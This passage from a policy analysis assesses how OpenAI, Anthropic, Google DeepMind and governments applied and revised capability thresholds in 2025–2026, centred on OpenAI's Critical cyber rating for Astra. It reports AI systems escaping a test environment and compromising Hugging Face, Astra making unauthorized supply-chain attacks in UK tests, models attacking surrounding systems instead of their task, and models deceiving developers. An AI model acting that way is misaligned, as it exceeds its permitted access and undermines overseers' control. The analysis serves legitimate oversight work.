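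On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI said that Astra had met the threshold. According to the system card, OpenAI's experts tested whether the model could work without human help. They gave it a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the public version. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

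Other results gave OpenAI some grounds for the opposite conclusion. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On the challenges rated Hard, the success rate rose from 17 to 39 percent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

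OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results and the vague wording of its own threshold to argue that the threshold hadn't been met. It declared the threshold met anyway, which is evidence that a developer doesn't always interpret a vague condition in its own favour.

### Pauses with two causes

OpenAI's pauses that summer are poor evidence of what the threshold achieved, because a security incident prompted some of them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. Astra wasn't involved in the incident.

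| When | What OpenAI did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume | The incident |
| For two weeks after the incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The incident, according to its September account. Its August account gave both causes |
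| From August 7 | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all use of the model with tools | The possible Critical rating |
| Until August 28 | Held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Both |
| Before the September 3 release | Took extra time to strengthen and test Astra's safeguards | Mainly the Critical rating |

The causes of the two-week pause are the hardest to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributed the pause to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, an OpenAI spokesperson linked it only to the incident, telling Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

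The later account is more plausible, since OpenAI needed to repair its research environment regardless of Astra's capabilities. The pause therefore shouldn't count as a success for the Preparedness Framework. The August 7 measures are better evidence that the framework worked, because OpenAI introduced them the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and they applied specifically to Astra.

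The incident also made the February complaint look less like a technicality. The disputed duty was meant to protect against a capable model acting outside its limits inside the company. OpenAI's models did that in July, and OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. But the incident involved different models and happened during a test, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rule in February.

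OpenAI wrote that the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company had stopped developing frontier models.

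### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. On August 18, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, but OpenAI said that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements. On August 28, it restarted the large training run for future versions of the model. It declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its promise, because "halt further development" has no exception for work under tighter security. Under that reading, the halt should have started on August 7 if OpenAI was treating a threshold it might have reached as one it had reached, as it did for High.

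OpenAI has two possible defences. It could say the promise applied only from September 1, when it made the formal designation. Or it could say its new security requirements were the Critical standard, which would mean it had specified one by August 7 and needed to stop only the work that didn't meet it. The second defence is better because it fits what the company did and doesn't depend on when it chose to announce its conclusion.

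Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't tell when OpenAI finished specifying the standard. The September 1 announcement sets two goals: to prevent malicious use of Astra's most dangerous abilities, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It doesn't give how often a safeguard may fail and still meet the standard, although the framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. OpenAI may have put these figures in its internal safeguards report, of which it published only a summary.

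Because of the order of events, OpenAI also gave up very little by formally declaring the threshold met. The company restricted some of the work while Astra's level was in doubt, and when it made the declaration, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Restricting work early was still better than waiting for proof before doing anything, but the case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop development if it had a Critical model and no safeguards ready.

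### Whether the safeguards were ready for release

The promise about release is easier to assess. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it, and the company's leaders approved the launch after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met the test's criteria.

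OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. It accepted that this would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The evidence that Astra would stay within its limits is more mixed. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face incident, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But on September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

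The two results are compatible, because a model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. On September 9, OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests didn't show that the model was reliable elsewhere. The card also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's finding would have been especially awkward under the 2023 framework, which required dependable evidence that a Critical model wouldn't start dangerous tasks on its own.

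### Outside evidence in December

Three months after the release, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provided a separate check on OpenAI's rating. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design, and planted no way in. It then tested whether models could find and follow a route through the network without help.

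GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The original GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

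The exercise is close to the second way of meeting OpenAI's threshold, which is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. It was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by these advantages alone, and it makes OpenAI's decision in September look sound.

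The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so its results are evidence about what Astra can do, not about whether OpenAI's protections would stop a member of the public from using those abilities.

### Alerts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no comparable crossing for its main 2025 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which is lower than the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro also reached no critical level, according to its November 2025 report.

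Anthropic and OpenAI were both unsure that summer whether their models had crossed a biology threshold, and acted as though they had. At Google DeepMind, an alert doesn't trigger the full response, and outsiders can't tell whether a model is safely below the critical level or has reached it and the developer has been slow to say so.

### Verdicts

In the table, "honoured" means that the company took the promised step on time. It doesn't mean that the step made the model safe.

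| Promise | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | The public release had them from the first day, but contractor chats ran without the filters for almost a year | Honoured in part |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security | Anthropic declared the standard met eight days after narrowing it | Honoured in part |
| OpenAI, July 2025: safeguards for a High biology rating | OpenAI gave early notice and had safeguards in place at launch | Honoured |
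| OpenAI, February 2026: misuse safeguards for a High cyber rating | OpenAI added safeguards and a programme for vetted users | Honoured |
| OpenAI, February 2026: misalignment safeguards for a High cyber rating | OpenAI said the duty didn't apply to this model, and a watchdog said it did | Disputed |
| OpenAI, August 2026: halt development of a Critical model until a standard exists | OpenAI paused some of the work, and outsiders can't tell when the standard was complete | Not checkable |
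| OpenAI, September 2026: safeguards before releasing a Critical model | OpenAI delayed the release, strengthened the safeguards and limited access | Honoured |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: closer assessment after an alert | The company described more testing and faster work on safeguards, most of it internal | Not checkable |

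## How conditions were rewritten before they took effect

A company can change what its framework requires without breaking a promise, by rewriting the promise before a model triggers it. Anthropic did this on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it again.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

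In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. If the protections for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would have to pause. The table compares the older versions with version 3.0, based mainly on GovAI's analysis. SL4 and SL5 are the two highest grades on the research organisation RAND's security scale, and SL4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

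| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready for the next level | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Security at higher levels | Anthropic promises roughly SL4 | Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 security and recommends SL4 to the whole industry |
| Levels further ahead | Tiers of safeguards for two levels beyond current models, though Anthropic never clearly defined the higher ones | Safeguards for the next level only |
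| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds. At the lower one, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic must show how it has made the risks acceptable | One threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, with no promise to show this |
| Other dangers | Radiological and nuclear weapons count, and cyberattacks are under assessment | All three are gone, and sabotage by AI systems is new |
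| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models, and a public list of safety goals |

For each threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks every leading developer would have to adopt to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

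The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it commits to itself grows with the danger. It expects to follow its own recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of weapons, it advises developers to make their models safe even from well-funded, well-staffed attackers, but promises only to apply its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to help policymakers with early detection. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would hold against a developer's own chief executive. Its own plans for that level include central logs of all critical development work, but it doesn't guarantee how safe the result would be.

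### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, it has, or will very soon have, a model over the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their protections, and delay until it does.

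Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Uncertainty can also prevent the promises from applying. If Anthropic had four close rivals and an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safeguards, it would have that evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

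Anthropic's old promise also allowed exceptions. GovAI found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to cases where any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

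### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic explained that ambiguity around its thresholds had weakened its case for action by others, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the higher requirements.

Ambiguity is a good reason to write clearer thresholds or to have a rule for doubtful cases, which Anthropic already had, but it is a weak reason to relax what happens once a model crosses a threshold. The political argument is stronger, because a pause intended to alarm governments does less good if they don't want to act. GovAI replied that a company with this view should push harder for regulation, and thought Anthropic was doing less than its own logic required. Since June, Anthropic has campaigned for a lower legal compute threshold, which partly answers that criticism.

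Anthropic illustrated how hard the higher requirements could be by citing RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". But the security standard that Anthropic turned into advice for the industry was roughly SL4, so RAND's judgement supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made.

All three reasons depend on an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". Six months later, OpenAI held back part of its work on Astra and still released the model in September. That is some evidence that a leading developer can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but little evidence that it could withstand the much longer pause that SL4 security might require.

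### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

Some critics felt that Anthropic had gone back on its word. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise as its models were approaching the capability levels at which it might apply. According to GovAI, the company had given the impression that the promise was binding and hadn't corrected people who took it that way.

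Anthropic replied that it had chosen to be open about the problem and change the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It also kept its existing safeguards. It could have left the promise in place and later defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to detect than an open change.

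The reply is partly fair, because withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. But it assumes that Anthropic could tell that its models hadn't reached the higher levels, and the zone of ambiguity makes that less certain. Version 3.0's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold, along with the duty attached to it, is especially troubling because that threshold was the next one due in AI research.

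Anthropic could also have waited. The old exit clause already covered rivals with weaker safeguards, so the company could have kept its promise until it needed the clause and then explained why it was using it. GovAI thought this would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

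But GovAI also thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and GovAI didn't expect them to react the same way to a report that described the risk as unacceptable but justified the release anyway.

Some of what Anthropic offered in exchange has already been useful. METR's critical reviews in October and November both covered sections of the new risk reports. The safety goals aren't binding, but Anthropic archives the old wording, and at least one goal has produced results. In February, the company set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after building an automated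 system and comparing it with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself and had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, so this is weak evidence about goals that would require it to give up a release.

The policy still has some effect. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

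### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Reworked the automated research threshold. Added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix | Slightly tighter on pausing, though without a promise |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
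| 3.3, May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrowed the automated research threshold. Required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, but let it limit the fully unredacted risk report to 200 or more employees instead of all regular staff | Mixed |

Calling a revision simply stricter or looser can mislead, as the weapons threshold shows. In version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But the model must now substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is probably harder than giving significant help.

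Version 3.4 changed how the automated research threshold treats cases where AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. Suppose AI progress has been running at 10 points a year on some index and would have fallen to 4 without AI's help. If AI keeps it at 10, research is going 2.5 times as fast as it otherwise would, but the overall rate hasn't doubled. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and in this example progress might continue at the same rate. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, at up to five times their cost, would still meet the threshold by a separate route.

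That is a coherent reason, but the timing was awkward. Anthropic privately estimated that AI was speeding up its research by just under a factor of two that summer, so it was changing a threshold that its models may have been close to. It did make the change publicly, as it posts every version with a marked-up copy of the changes. Version 3.4 was still in force in early December.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

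OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) was less controversial but dropped a category of danger from its list. It introduced five criteria for the capabilities OpenAI would track. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified.

Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until then, did not meet the criteria. The company would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed, but it was most likely the last, since propaganda tends to do its damage gradually. There is a reasonable case for handling gradual harms differently, but after the change, no level of persuasive ability would require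 OpenAI to hold back a model under the framework.

Others in the field reached a different conclusion. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and persuasion is one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Harmful manipulation has also returned to OpenAI's own documents, as one of the risks covered by its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

OpenAI put five more capabilities, including sandbagging and long-range autonomy, in a research category without thresholds because it was still working out how they could cause harm and how to test for them. The framework therefore had no threshold for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI later said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

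In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework now covered only dangers that were already named and measurable. This limit partly follows from having conditions that outsiders can check. But a danger can be serious before anyone has a good test for it, and under OpenAI's criteria a danger that lacks good tests gets no threshold instead of a cautious one. Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which had required little of OpenAI but helped people follow how close a model was to the levels that required more.

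### OpenAI's competitor clause

The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the wider world had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment in public,
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
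- keep its own safeguards more protective.

These conditions make the clause much better than a general right to match competitors. The public acknowledgement matters most, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its requirements and could ask for the evidence.

Even so, several companies with the same clause could lead each other to lower their standards. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 60 percent of dangerous requests and everyone else's stop 95 percent. A second developer could drop to 80 percent, arguing that attackers will use the weakest model anyway. A third could then point to two weaker rivals and drop to 75 percent. Both would still be more protective than the first developer and could say that their own change added little risk, but the average level of protection would have fallen substantially.

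OpenAI didn't rely on the clause when it released Astra, which it justified under the ordinary condition for a release.

### The rewriting that began in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

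A company has the most to gain from a convenient change at that point. But OpenAI had also just learned from the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin, nobody was monitoring the model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do. A framework built mainly around release decisions offered little protection against a danger during testing. The measures OpenAI adopted at the time were stricter than its old practice.

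OpenAI also kept using the existing definition, apart from its small change of wording, and in September designated Astra as Critical under it instead of waiting for a new one.

It is less clear who has been rewriting the conditions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them when staff use them, and protects against misuse after release. No replacement for the 2025 framework had appeared by early December, so outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI has committed to the stricter practices of August.

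### Five ways to rewrite a condition

Companies have changed what their conditions require in five main ways.

| Move | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the capability | Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept the higher one | A model needs more ability to trigger anything |
| Raise the standard of proof | In 2024, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. In version 3.0, the automated research threshold applied once Anthropic "determine[d]" that a model had the capability | Doubtful cases no longer count |
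| Weaken the response | In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint" | A model that reaches it prompts more testing and preparation instead of stricter safeguards |
| Add an exit tied to competitors | OpenAI's clause of 2025, and Anthropic's wider exit of 2024 | The company can do less if a rival does less |
| Leave later levels undefined | In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it needed them | The company decides what the condition means when a model is already near it |

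Leaving a level undefined is the hardest kind of change to notice, because it can be done without editing the text. Anthropic says it left ASL-4 and above largely blank on purpose, hoping to fill them in once it understood more. OpenAI's response to Critical models had a similar gap. In August, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as a guide for spotting progress and "then planning what our company would do". By that description, much of the response was always going to be planned later.

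Leaving details open can be sensible, since a list of safeguards written in 2023 for the models of 2027 would probably be wrong. But a promise such as "We will pause unless we have adequate safeguards" commits a company to very little until someone defines "adequate", even though it sounds strict.

Small changes also add up. If three revisions each keep 80 percent of the cases covered before them, only about half of the original cases are still covered at the end. Each changelog would describe a modest edit, so anyone checking a framework should compare the current version with the original as well as with the previous one.

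### Goalpost-moving or honest revision

None of the five moves is always dishonest. In the case of Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, the company had set the original threshold before it had a clear idea of the danger, and later concluded that a model at that level wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards. If that was correct, keeping the threshold would have cost money and made nobody safer. Five tests help distinguish a revision like this from goalpost-moving.

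A change to a condition is more suspicious when a model is close to the threshold, and most suspicious after the company has seen a result it doesn't like. But companies also learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, so suspicious timing is a reason to examine the change more closely, not proof that it was unjustified.

A company seldom has a selfish reason to make its own rules stricter, so loosening a rule needs a better explanation than tightening one. If a revision tightens some rules and loosens others, each change needs its own explanation, because more frequent reports, for example, don't make up for a weaker duty to pause.

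The stated reason for rewriting a condition should explain that particular change. "Our models face competition" could justify loosening any safeguard at any time, whereas "this security standard isn't achievable yet" applies to one standard, and only until someone achieves it.

A company that rewrites a condition should be able to point to evidence it didn't have when it wrote the old text, and that evidence should bear on the reason it gives for the change. Citing competition fails this test more often than companies admit, because they knew about their rivals when they made the promise.

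**Use of the old text.** A company that believes in its revision can still apply the old condition to models it already covered, or at least publish what the old condition would have required. This is the most telling of the five because the company has to give something up.

| Revision | Timing | Direction | Reason and evidence | Old text still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Models near some thresholds | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Detailed reasons, but the situation they describe hadn't arisen | In part. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but dropped the lower research threshold |
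| Anthropic, automated research in version 3.4 | Private estimate close to two | Looser | A clear reason that came from discussion of the wording, not from new evidence | No |
| OpenAI, persuasion in 2025 | No crossing announced | Looser | General criteria, with no explanation of which one persuasion failed | No |
| OpenAI, competitor clause | Three months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology | Looser, with limits | A possible future release by a rival | Yes, for Astra |
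| OpenAI, 2026 rewriting | Just after the first doubts about Astra | Tighter in practice, with no new text yet | The escape and Astra's abilities both bear on it | Yes, for Astra |

On these tests, OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the least well justified of the five. Anthropic's version 3.0 loosened a far more important promise, but the company explained the change publicly and at length, so people could see what they had lost and argue about it. Anthropic's revision of the research threshold falls between the two. The company had a good reason for it, but would have been more convincing if it had also published whether its summer models met the earlier wording.

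### Retroactive if-then commitments

Supporters of retroactive if-then commitments have a more radical answer to rewriting. They want developers to behave as though they had committed to sensible conditions several years ago. Someone in 2020 might have said that AI development should pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. Coming close would be enough because the point is to act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

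People get used to each new ability as it arrives, and behaviour that would have alarmed them in 2020 is now described routinely in safety reports. Asking what their earlier selves would have said can counter this gradual acceptance by bringing the alarm back. It can also reveal gaps in a framework, such as Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold.

Using a promise invented today to assign duties has a serious hindsight problem, because whoever invents it already knows what AI has done and can choose the condition to fit. If a reasonable person in 2020 could have picked any of 20 warning signs, each with an independent 15 percent chance of appearing by now without much real danger, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one had appeared. A critic could then claim that everyone would have promised to act on that sign. A company could likewise choose a sign that hasn't appeared to avoid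 a duty.

Anthropic wrote an early condition about AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, and a year later decided it was too strict. An imaginary promise from 2020 has no such history, so its supporters can assume it would have survived everything people learned afterwards. These supporters also leave the end of the pause to a future agreement among researchers who disagree about a great deal, so it might never end.

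Older policy documents offer a firmer basis for the same complaint. OpenAI's 2023 framework required reliable evidence that a Critical model wouldn't begin catastrophic tasks on its own, and Anthropic's version 2.2 required a case for safety once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Both companies published these conditions in dated documents before they knew which models would meet them. A critic can ask what either document would have required of a model released this year, and the company can't deny that it made the commitment.

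## Governments and laws with conditions for revision

Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite their conditions without outside approval. A law that contains a condition usually also sets out who may change the condition and how. Governments have provided for revision in three ways. Some have announced that they will wait and act only if certain evidence appears. Some have written a threshold into law and let officials update it. Others have required a review on a fixed date, regardless of what has happened by then.

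### Waiting for evidence on open weights

In 2024, the US government had to decide whether to restrict the publication of model weights, which can't be recalled once downloaded. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restrictions for the time being. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence couldn't show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have made it harder to gather the missing evidence. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems".

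NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have at least one indicator, a threshold for that indicator, and a set of possible responses. NTIA said the government should consider stepping in once an indicator crossed its threshold and the added risk from open models "substantially" outweighed the added benefit.

That burden of proof requires someone to show the danger first, which is a problem when a release cannot be undone. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence might arrive only after a developer had built or released a dangerous model. It proposed watching closed models, which usually gain a capability first, and called the time until open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. Three months is long enough to issue an emergency order but too short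 to pass most laws, so the thresholds and the legal powers would have to be ready before the closed model appeared.

An appendix shows how a decision might work for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. The example uses two indicators, how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting the materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain closed models with sensitive data.

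| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
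| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The grid is more specific than most company frameworks about who the model helps, and it allows for responses that don't involve AI. If a hobbyist could make a weapon from lightly regulated supplies, tighter rules for suppliers might work better than rules for developers. But the grid doesn't include a success rate, a deadline or a comparison with what the same person could do without AI, and the agency in charge "may or may not" recommend any of the options. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

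### Whether the United States built the monitoring

NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It was counting on the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025, after President Trump had rescinded the executive order behind the report, his administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept testing models. In September 2025, the centre published a comparison of leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. This comparison is close to the measurement of the gap that NTIA wanted.

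No public list of indicators and thresholds seems to have followed, and without one the policy was only a decision to wait. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA and encouraged open-weight models.

Some of the evidence has since appeared, at least in closed models. The report covered models that could lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Evidence on weapons is still inconclusive. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported that rating in December. By NTIA's logic, the time to prepare for a capability in open models starts when a closed model has it. If open models are still about three months behind, including in hacking, an open model with similar abilities could appear around the end of 2026.

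NTIA's passage on human control is now the most outdated. In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident, NTIA called the risk to human control "as-yet speculative" and said it couldn't discuss that risk in depth, partly because AI agents couldn't do complex, open-ended tasks on their own.

NTIA's rule called for someone to compare the evidence against thresholds chosen beforehand, and there is no public sign that anyone did. The evidence does not prove that the government should have restricted open weights, because the rule also requires officials to weigh the benefits, and the most worrying evidence concerns models whose weights nobody has published.

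### Britain's promise to legislate when confident

The UK announced a similar policy in February 2024. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* made a "pro-innovation case" for binding requirements on the few companies developing highly capable general-purpose models, but the government did not impose any at that point. According to Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation*, it waited because even narrow measures might miss the real risks or quickly become outdated if introduced too soon.

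Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2024) quotes the UK government's condition for legislating: "We will legislate when we are confident it is the right thing to do." A government that hasn't legislated can always say it isn't confident yet, so no observation could show that it had broken this promise. The full response was somewhat more specific, saying that ministers would consider a law if existing protections were no longer adequate, if neither voluntary measures nor existing powers could deal with the risk, and if a targeted law could do so without unduly holding back innovation. Ministers would judge all of this themselves, and the response didn't specify any capability or test.

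The response did include one prediction about the technology. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, it said voluntary measures might become "incommensurate to the risk" if highly capable systems kept developing at the current rate. Epoch AI's index suggests that progress has since sped up, which would meet that condition. But because the response said only "might", the government could still argue that voluntary measures are adequate.

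The UK had less trouble with monitoring than the United States. It had already set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which has since produced some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. Its ordinary regulators were less prepared. Travers Smith notes that a House of Lords committee had found that several of them, including the communications and competition regulators, had no employees dedicated to AI governance. The institute put the UK in a good position to notice a dangerous capability, but the UK hadn't decided how it would respond to one.

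The government also expected to publish an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of 2024, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. Labour won the general election that July, so a different government was in office when the deadline came. The new ministers said in their first King's Speech that they would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but they hadn't introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, a UK bill sought to ban superintelligent AI altogether. A ban would go much further than the targeted requirements of 2024.

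A policy statement is easy to make, but a later government can drop it without repealing anything. A condition written into law stays in force after an election unless legislators vote to remove it.

### Updating a threshold in the EU

Thresholds in law go out of date, sometimes within months. The US executive order of October 2023 covered models with "tens of billions of parameters". The following July, NTIA pointed to Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to be covered but beat the larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

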